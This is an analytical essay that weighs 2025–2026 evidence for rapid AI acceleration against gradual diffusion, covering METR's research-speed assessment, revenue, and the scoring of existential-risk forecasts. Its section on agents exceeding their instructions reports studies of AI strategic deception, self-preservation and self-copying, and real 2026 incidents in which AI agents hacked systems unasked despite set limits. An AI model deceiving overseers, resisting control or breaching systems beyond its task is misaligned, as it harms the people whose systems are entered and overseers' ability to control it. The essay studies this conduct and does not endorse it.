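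The conditional-trees study also shows how far off estimates can be when people treat related events as independent. Seven superforecasters considered four of the most informative questions together and gave a forecast for each of the sixteen combinations of yes and no. If all four alarming events happened, their estimate of extinction would rise by a factor of 10.7. Earlier ratings of each event separately gave average factors of 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. Multiplying those gives about 1,400, which would raise their average estimate of 0.25 percent to more than 350 percent. Extreme answers from individuals inflated some of the separate averages, which helps explain why two of them exceed the combined factor. But much of the excess comes from multiplying the factors as if the events were unrelated, when an AI system that seeks power is also more likely to cause deaths.

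In that later survey, the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94 percent, nearly four times the July 2023 figure. Two of them had raised their forecasts substantially, perhaps because of events or because working through the combinations had changed their minds. When the 2030 questions have answers, FRI can check whether people update as much as they said they would.

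## What has the evidence of 2025 and 2026 shown?

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors, gives many dated numbers, so anyone can check its predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to write a timeline. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look much as it did in 2025. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that forecasting through scenarios only makes sense to people who already expect superintelligence. They have a point, but their choice makes the comparison lopsided, because delays count against *AI 2027* but can hardly count against an account without dates. Where Narayanan and Kapoor gave no number, a forecaster has to estimate how likely they would have thought a result was, while trying to forget that it happened.

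### How fast AI has improved

Much of the argument about speed concerns time horizons. METR used to estimate that they doubled every seven months. In early 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and found a much faster recent pace. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts that pace at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been putting a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, and they can't keep raising that share for long.

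AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the horizons with two curves from April 2025. Horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as a central forecast from the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on its published graph, which contained an error. Someone who relied on the graph would think progress was a third slower than predicted, although the team can fairly say that it roughly matched the model's forecast.

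The forecast's being on time so far is weak evidence, because its curve gets steeper. It reaches an 80 percent time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025. Three working weeks are 120 hours, roughly 270 times as long. Reaching that horizon in 13 months would take eight doublings, one every seven weeks.

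METR may not be able to tell whether that happened. It estimated Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, but the upper end of the range was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. To measure a three-week horizon, it would need many tasks that take skilled people weeks. Once a system completes nearly every task in the set, the result is only a lower bound on its horizon. METR can't tell from a lower bound whether doublings are coming at a steady rate or getting faster, which is what the two sides disagree about.

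Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale, so it remains useful after AI masters any one of them. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project put the best model at 161 and the growth rate at 15 points a year, about the rate Epoch AI had measured since 2024. This is little reason to favor either scenario, because both are compatible with rapid, steady progress at this stage.

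In early 2026, the team judged that overall progress on its measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace. But OpenAI's revenue exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

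The 65 percent depends on how the team averaged its 15 predictions. A plain average gives 75 percent and the median is 84 percent, but seven of the predictions are about computing power. The team didn't want those to dominate, so it first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power. In mid-2026 it graded *AI 2027* again and got 70 to 90 percent. It had by then dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 test scores, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, so some of the improvement comes from grading a different list. The team was also grading its own predictions, although it published its spreadsheet for others to check.

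Either figure is better evidence about dates than about which scenario is right. At 65 percent of the pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027, which would still be rapid acceleration. Both teams also expected much the same thing for the period graded so far, and the AI Futures Project warned that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to tell with confidence whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. Its forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers got later during 2025, then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

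*AI 2027*'s predictions about technology and money have held up fairly well, but its predictions about people and governments have done worse. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. Its largest quantitative error was about how much the public would care about AI, at least on the survey the team had chosen. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed the same pattern in a forecast that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which was very accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about its social effects. This pattern is a good reason to doubt the arms race and political details in *AI 2027*, but a weaker reason to doubt the acceleration.

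### AI that speeds up AI research

The acceleration depends on how much AI helps to improve AI. *AI 2027* predicted that by the end of 2026, software research would be 1.9 times as fast with AI as without it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to systems that keep improving themselves. In their joint statement in Asterisk, both teams expected that before strong AGI, automating parts of research would speed it up, "but not dramatically so".

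For most of this period the evidence came from asking people, and it was poor. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer to finish their tasks with AI tools from early 2025 than without them. Yet Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, and by October users of its best internal model reported a factor of about 12. METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the small sample, the wording and the general difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

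The factor of 12 could be accurate and still overstate how much faster the company's research is overall. Suppose AI makes half of the research 12 times as fast and doesn't help with the other half. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 50 + 50 / 12, or about 54 days, so the company is only 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI finished the first half instantly, the company would be only twice as fast. Both teams had this kind of bottleneck in mind.

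METR published much better evidence on November 5, 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

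If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, then AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. The prediction of 1.9 was for software research alone, but AI progress also comes from larger computers. Suppose software and computing power each used to contribute half. If computing power still contributes 0.5 and the total is now 1.8, software contributes 1.3, which is 2.6 times what it did before and above the prediction. The AI Futures Project calculates that METR's estimate would put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Zvi quotes that calculation in *Quickly, There's No Time* and adds that Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this only about a 4 percent chance. Lifland moved his median forecast for when an AI system will outperform human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027.

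Anthropic's rules define dramatic acceleration as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, writes that she thinks Anthropic has already met it. If she is right, and if the two teams meant something like what Anthropic means by "dramatic", their shared prediction failed within about a year.

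There are several reasons for caution. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news site's summary, reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is Anthropic catching up. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the released models alone could still be read as showing one jump and otherwise steady growth; the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It added that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have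 been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

Outsiders can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with private data and found that the public version understated the acceleration. This is evidence against the natural suspicion that Anthropic exaggerated its progress because it was about to sell shares.

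This comes close to the audited doubling of research speed in the earlier illustrative table, which the forecaster thought 50 percent likely under rapid acceleration and 10 percent likely under gradual diffusion. She shouldn't apply the whole factor of 5, because METR's estimate could be wrong. Suppose an assessment like this one had an 80 percent chance of appearing if the speed had doubled and a 20 percent chance if it hadn't. Its probability is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 under rapid acceleration, and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 under gradual diffusion. The factor falls from 5 to about 1.9, and her odds of 3 to 1 for gradual diffusion fall to about 1.6 to 1. If Anthropic published the missing evidence and it held up, she would have to move much further toward rapid acceleration.

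The assessment doesn't settle whether the acceleration will lead to further acceleration. People still direct the research at Anthropic, and most of the gain comes from AI working as an assistant, which is how both teams expected AI to work before strong AGI. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work. The bottlenecks that matter most to Narayanan and Kapoor are outside the company, in the slow process of getting AI to work for customers, so eleven weeks inside Anthropic couldn't reveal much about them.

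### Use and revenue

*AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would have $55 billion in annual revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation in 2026. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. Some months later, in a discussion on Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland said that revenue had pulled further ahead and that valuations, which had lagged, were about on track.

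Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about 10 times a year and OpenAI 3 to 4 times. If one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5 times a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows 10 times, their total goes from $11 billion to $45 billion and then to $222.5 billion. Annual growth in the total rises from 4.1 to 4.9 times, although neither company has sped up. It will keep rising only if the faster company keeps up its pace as it gets bigger, and the AI Futures Project expects Anthropic to slow to between 5 and 7 times a year.

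Narayanan and Kapoor made no comparable revenue forecast and look at different numbers. They distinguish deployment, which makes a product available, from diffusion, in which people change how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. The share of US doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 to 12 percent in a year. These figures illustrate how a product can be widely available but little used, but they predate most of the revenue growth, and someone should collect them again.

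Customers don't usually pay tens of billions of dollars for something they hardly use, so the revenue is evidence of diffusion, though not that organisations have changed much. A company that buys coding assistants for its programmers adds to AI revenue immediately, but may take years to reorganise its work around them, as factory owners did with electric motors. Second Thoughts similarly argues that the roughly $60 billion a year OpenAI and Anthropic were earning together in the spring of 2026 is enormous for such a young technology, but less than we would expect if AI were as useful in ordinary work as its test scores suggest. A forecaster might judge revenue growth this fast to be about one and a half times as likely under rapid acceleration as under gradual diffusion.

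She should also avoid using it again in another form. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate when AI would be able to take over coding at a leading company, based on time horizons, the speed-up in programmers' work, and revenue. The three dates were close together, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards results that confirmed their views. All three methods also depend on the same model of how fast AI is improving. Their agreement is some evidence, but much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent teams would be.

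### Agents that exceed their instructions

The two teams disagree about how easily people can control AI, but they made similar predictions about its behaviour in the near future. *AI 2027* predicted that the systems of 2025 would flatter their users and would tell serious lies only in staged demonstrations. Both teams agreed in the joint statement that AI would keep acting against people's intentions, often in ways that tests miss. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep AI under control without making it share their aims, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. The AI 2027 team thinks such controls will fail once AI is far more capable than people.

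*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful review of the experiments. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They then combined the ratings into a grade for the evidence on each property.

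The overall grade for loss of control was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, but researchers couldn't rule out that the systems were imitating patterns in response to artificial prompts. The only two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. The evidence leaned against systems having situational awareness, which is knowledge of what they are and what circumstances they are in. None of the 19 studies did well on whether its results would hold in real use.

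Results like these should change the odds only a little in either direction. If an experiment doesn't resemble real use, a system might deceive researchers only in the experiment, or behave well there and badly elsewhere. Uuk and colleagues add that no responsible researcher could run a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, so the weak grade did not come from leaving out the alarming work. The studies cover systems available up to mid-2025, and newer systems may behave differently.

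AI agents were behind several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026, and some of the agents belonged to leading AI companies. These incidents happened in the real world rather than in artificial settings. They show that agents can get into real computer systems, that they sometimes do so without being asked, and that the limits people had set didn't always stop them. This is strong evidence that systems can act outside their instructions, but much weaker evidence that they would seek lasting power.

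An agent that hacks a computer to finish a task may have no use for the access afterwards, just as a student who breaks into a school office to copy the exam questions may lose all interest in the office once the exam is over. Better evidence of power-seeking would be an agent that kept its access after the task was done, collected money or computing power that the task didn't require, resisted correction, and did these things across many unrelated tasks. The incidents don't rule out power-seeking in later systems. The theoretical argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so an agent with an ordinary goal might seek it once it is capable enough to plan that far ahead. Someone who thinks the incidents are 80 percent likely if AI is heading towards power-seeking, and 60 percent likely if agents are just careless about rules, should multiply her odds of power-seeking by about 1.3.

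Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that control isn't particularly hard looks less convincing after the incidents, since companies with a lot of expertise failed to keep their agents within bounds. They could answer that the companies hadn't taken ordinary security precautions. Similar incidents after companies had tightened their controls would weaken that answer. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say, correctly, that their arguments about safety and about economic change are largely separate. A failure of control in a test or an office doesn't make AI spread through the economy faster, so the incidents leave the relative odds of rapid acceleration and gradual diffusion roughly unchanged.

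The incidents also make a misuse catastrophe somewhat more likely, because an agent that can break into a company unasked can presumably do so when a criminal asks. We learn almost nothing about gradual disempowerment from the incidents or from the review, which deliberately left out cases in which people hand over decisions to AI.

### When both sides are surprised

In November 2025 both teams thought that the world of early 2029 would probably still look much like their own, and that AI would not be able to discover new science independently. On November 26, 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter about AI, that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out, and it was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The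 issue also describes many other new proofs, some of them from Google.

The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. It was 17.4 million lines long until Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If Lean accepts a proof, a hidden gap in the reasoning is very unlikely. People still have to check that the statement in the file is the Riemann hypothesis and that the file doesn't assume anything it shouldn't, but they can do both without reading the whole proof. A newsletter has reported the result, but until mathematicians independent of Anthropic run the file themselves and confirm it, a careful forecaster should treat it as probable, not settled.

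Even a confirmed proof wouldn't clearly refute the prediction. Some people wouldn't count mathematics as science, because it needs no experiments. Alpoge's part also matters, since an AI system that carries out a mathematician's plan is less independent than one that finds its own. The prediction would have been easier to test if the two teams had said how much human help they would allow. But both teams would probably have given a very low probability if asked in 2025 whether AI might help to prove the Riemann hypothesis within a year.

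A later development is too unclear to use as evidence. On December 4, Zvi's *AI #197* described a joint statement by three US government bodies about recent advances in cryptography, and an appeal by eight technology companies for a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. Neither the discovery nor AI's part in it was public yet.

When a result was unlikely under two scenarios, the odds between them change only according to how much less likely it was under one than the other. The woman who gave gradual diffusion 60 percent, rapid acceleration 20 percent and everything else 20 percent might have thought such a proof 4 percent likely under gradual diffusion and 6 percent likely under rapid acceleration. Her odds then fall from 3 to 1 to 2 to 1. The probability of "everything else" may change more. If she guesses that the proof was 12 percent likely under it, multiplying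 each scenario's probability by its chance of producing the proof gives 2.4, 1.2 and 2.4 percent, a total of 6. Dividing by the total gives 40, 20 and 40 percent. Rapid acceleration has gained on gradual diffusion but is still at 20 percent, while the probability that both accounts are wrong has doubled.

The "something else" might be that AI improves quickly on tasks where a machine can check the answer and slowly on everything else. It could then settle old conjectures while still booking flights badly. A computer can check a proof in Lean and can often check whether a program works, and the index behind METR's estimate also consists of tasks with easily checked results. This scenario, which neither team wrote, would explain much of the evidence from 2026. But it was made up after the fact, so it deserves credit only for what it correctly predicts next, such as much slower progress in management,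 law or laboratory biology.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, nor should a disappointing model make anyone more favourable to it, because they predict that AI's effects will be slow, not that AI will be weak. This is a fair response to the proof, since proving a theorem doesn't require customers to change how they work. It is less convincing about the speed of research. They conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself, and METR's assessment is evidence that self-improvement has become more likely.

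### The measurements the two teams promised

The joint statement promised distinguishing metrics but gave no list or date, and it is unclear whether the two teams have published any together. Separately, the AI Futures Project tracks company revenues, time horizons, a selection of harder tests and how much AI speeds up research. Narayanan and Kapoor intended to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early-warning system that would show when agents become able to transform particular kinds of work. They think this ability is necessary for large effects but not always sufficient, so they would also want to see whether the effects follow.

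"AI as Normal Technology" makes at least one prediction that both teams could turn into a test. It predicts that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple software. People and AI can answer the same questions by the same deadline, and the results will show who was better. The paper makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, but that is harder to judge because someone has to decide what a person's interests are.

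Lifland expects plenty of evidence to favour one view or the other before strong AGI arrives, but he worries that people won't change their minds because none of it will be conclusive. The table shows how that could happen. Its last column gives a rough judgement of how many times more likely each piece of evidence was under rapid acceleration than under gradual diffusion. Multiplying the ratios gives 4.5, but the faster research, the revenue and the proof all come partly from the same improvement in AI, so a total of 2 or 3 is easier to defend.

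| Evidence | What *AI 2027* or its team expected | What Narayanan and Kapoor expected | What happened | Main weakness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Time horizon of three working weeks by the end of 2026 | Rapid progress possible, with slow effects | 65 percent of the predicted pace at first, later 70 to 90 percent | The team graded itself, and METR's tasks are too short | About 1 |
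| AI speeding up AI research | Software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | No dramatic speed-up before strong AGI | METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had about doubled, mostly because of AI | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence | About 2 |
| Use and revenue | $55 billion a year for the leading company in 2026 | Slow change in how people work | Revenue ahead of the prediction by spring 2026 | Revenue doesn't show whether organisations have changed | About 1.5 |
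| Loss of control | Continued misalignment, with controls failing later | Continued misalignment, with control not especially hard | Weak experimental evidence, and real hacking incidents | Breaking rules differs from seeking lasting power | About 1 |
| Scientific discovery | Probably no independent discoveries by early 2029 | The same | A reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and a mathematician | Independent checks and the extent of human help | About 1.5 |

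## Whose judgement deserves weight?

The ratios in that table are judgements, and different people would choose different ones. A reader who can't examine the evidence herself might rely on people who know a lot about AI, or on people who have forecast other things well. In 2022 FRI, the institute that later ran the adversarial collaboration, brought both groups together to discuss the dangers of this century. The two groups didn't agree, so the reader still has to decide whom to believe.

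### Four months without agreement

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had four stages and rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce good predictions.

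The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave extinction from AI a 3 percent chance, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. The AI experts also disagreed with each other. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of them said 12 percent or more and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less, which is nearly fifty times lower. Choosing a different expert could therefore change the estimate more than switching from experts to superforecasters.

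Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between short-run and long-run forecasts is weak support for their explanation, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable would also forecast a few ordinary years and then a disaster, as Yudkowsky did when he looked for a bet with Christiano. The overestimate is harder to explain that way, because holding a view about AI doesn't give someone a reason to misjudge how worried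 other participants are.

Participants who commented on FRI's announcement also blamed the format for the lack of agreement. They had argued in written comments, often with anonymous teammates, and one recalled that replies usually took more than a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. But the adversarial collaboration used video calls and didn't produce agreement either, so the format is probably only part of the explanation.

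### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, and such formulas predict these well.

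The experts did do better on AI. The table shows how much probability each group had given to the results that AI systems achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
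| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Multiplying the ratios for the four results would give the experts 65 times as much credit as the superforecasters, but the results aren't independent, so a factor of 3 or 4 is easier to defend.

The experts may have done better because they understood AI, or because experts tend to expect more change in their own fields. Climate technology offers a small test. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow.

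FRI also compared participants' accuracy with their views on long-run risk and found correlations close to zero. This undercuts a common reason for preferring the lower estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that if anyone's extinction forecasts deserve weight, superforecasters' do, because earlier research found that trained forecasters outperform experts. In this tournament they didn't, and the more accurate participants weren't consistently less worried. The accuracy results therefore give no reason to prefer 0.38 percent to 3 percent. They also give little reason to prefer 3 percent, since people can accurately predict how fast AI improves and still misjudge the risk of extinction.

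Luck decides much of anyone's score on 38 questions, and because luck is unrelated to what people believe about extinction, it could hide a modest correlation between forecasting skill and those beliefs. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the two estimates are equally good, or that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, and FRI can then repeat the comparison over a longer period.

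### Why a good record says little about rare events

A longer record would still be of little use in judging who forecasts extinction well, because of how forecasts are scored. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is 0, and worse forecasts have more negative scores. Suppose a disaster has a true chance of one in a million, and one forecaster says 1 percent while another gives the right figure. If the disaster doesn't happen, the first scores ln 0.99, or about −0.01, and the second scores almost exactly 0. The first forecaster's estimate was 10,000 times too high, but she could make up the difference by saying 71 percent instead of 70 about an ordinary event that then happens.

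Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to ask how many forecasts it would take to show that one forecaster is better than another. Forecasters F and G predict different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never gives a forecast below 1 percent, so F is better.

Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1 percent, and on those events F's expected advantage is at most about 0.01. Averaged over all events, the advantage is at most 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001 per forecast. Both forecasters' scores also vary by chance. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average over N forecasts typically varies by √(0.1/N). For N = 100 million that is about 0.00003, small enough to detect an advantage of 0.0001. The Brier score is the squared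 difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). It is even less sensitive, because F's advantage shrinks to about 0.000001 and the number of forecasts needed to detect it rises to about a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating small risks. Their numbers depend on F and G answering different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and by a similar calculation about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. A test made up entirely of rare events would need far fewer. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If she were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so she has probably been exaggerating. This method works for engine failures, which are rare but numerous,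 but Narayanan and Kapoor are right about extinction by AI, the case that matters to them, because there aren't 300 similar events to ask about.

Underestimating a rare event doesn't hurt a forecaster's score until the event happens. Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and one man always puts it at one in a million while one woman always says 1 percent. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, he scores slightly better than she does every year the disaster doesn't happen, and there is a 61 percent chance that it won't happen in 50 years. If it does happen, he scores −13.8 for that year and she scores −4.6. He would need about 900 quiet years to make up the difference, and if he had said zero, his penalty would be infinite.

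After extinction, nobody would be left to apply the penalty. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) compares this to asking an employee how likely her company is to go bankrupt. Only a surviving company can pay her, so her best strategy is to say zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the logarithmic score pushes forecasters towards the top of their range, because it gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens. Their point has some merit, but part of the effect is justified. A forecaster who finds 0.01, 0.1 and 2 percent equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.7 percent. That is seven times her middle value, but it is the right probability for a single event.

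A more worrying source of inflation is how people handle small probabilities. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research showing that people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction by six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee, commenting personally, thought this would affect the tournament's participants less because experts had already formed views and superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much less. If the wording changed superforecasters' answers by even a factor of ten, the effect would be larger than the gap between them and the AI experts.

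Track records can also mislead because forecasters choose their questions. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better) can expect 0.25 on a question whose true probability is 50 percent, even if she knows that probability exactly. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves more generally that anyone who wants a good average should skip the hard questions.

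### Paying people to agree

Reciprocal scoring is an attempt to judge forecasts on questions that may never be resolved. Organisers split good forecasters into two teams and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and reach the truth, the best way to predict them is to look for the truth too. The tournament used incentives of this kind for its long-run questions.

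In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the idea with 1,284 people, who made ten forecasts of things such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. Some could win a prize for accuracy, some for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the rest only through a random draw. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which scored each person's whole range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

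Lehmann points out that the participants may have assumed superforecasters would be close to the truth, which made guessing the truth an obvious strategy. The participants could also look up recent prices and case counts. Two teams of equals predicting each other's forecasts about AI extinction would have much less information to use.

The method's main weakness is a mathematical assumption. Karger and colleagues assume that each forecaster receives independent information that may be wrong but is centred on the true value, so individual errors cancel out. Suppose the true risk is 1 percent, but both teams have read the same alarming books and settle on 5 percent. Forecasters who report 5 percent get excellent scores, and a lone forecaster who correctly reports 1 percent loses points. The same thing would happen if the true risk were 5 percent and both teams had settled on 1 percent.

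They argue that a forecaster should use private information, such as an obscure article. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. But this only helps with facts that people find independently, because 50 people who share an assumption will probably all miss the same flaw in it. The tournament's published medians make the problem worse, because future participants can score well by staying close to them.

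FRI found that the people who best predicted other participants' views gave lower estimates of every risk. This favours the lower estimates only if people who are good at predicting others' views also tend to be right about the distant future. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring but say that people should treat such measures "warily" until they have been shown to work against real outcomes. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 related methods and couldn't yet recommend any for practical use, though he found one study in which a similar method improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did.

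### Combining forecasts

If forecasters make different mistakes, combining their answers removes some of the error. In the tournament's accuracy check, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, a large gain. But for small probabilities, the result depends heavily on the method used to combine the forecasts.

Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1, 0.4, 1, 3 and 25 percent. The median is 1 percent and the mean is 5.9 percent. The geometric mean of odds, the kind of average used for Froolow's 1.6 percent, is 1.3 percent. The table shows what happens if one person changes their answer.

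| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1% | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| The most worried person says 50% instead of 25% | 1% | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| The least worried person says one in a billion instead of 0.1% | 1% | 5.9% | 0.08% |

The mean depends mostly on the most worried person's estimate, while one very dismissive estimate can pull the geometric mean of odds close to zero. The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks one of the five is correct but has no idea which, for the same reason as in the earlier coin example. Extreme answers in either direction have little effect on the median, which is useful if those answers are careless but a drawback if someone has good reason for alarm.

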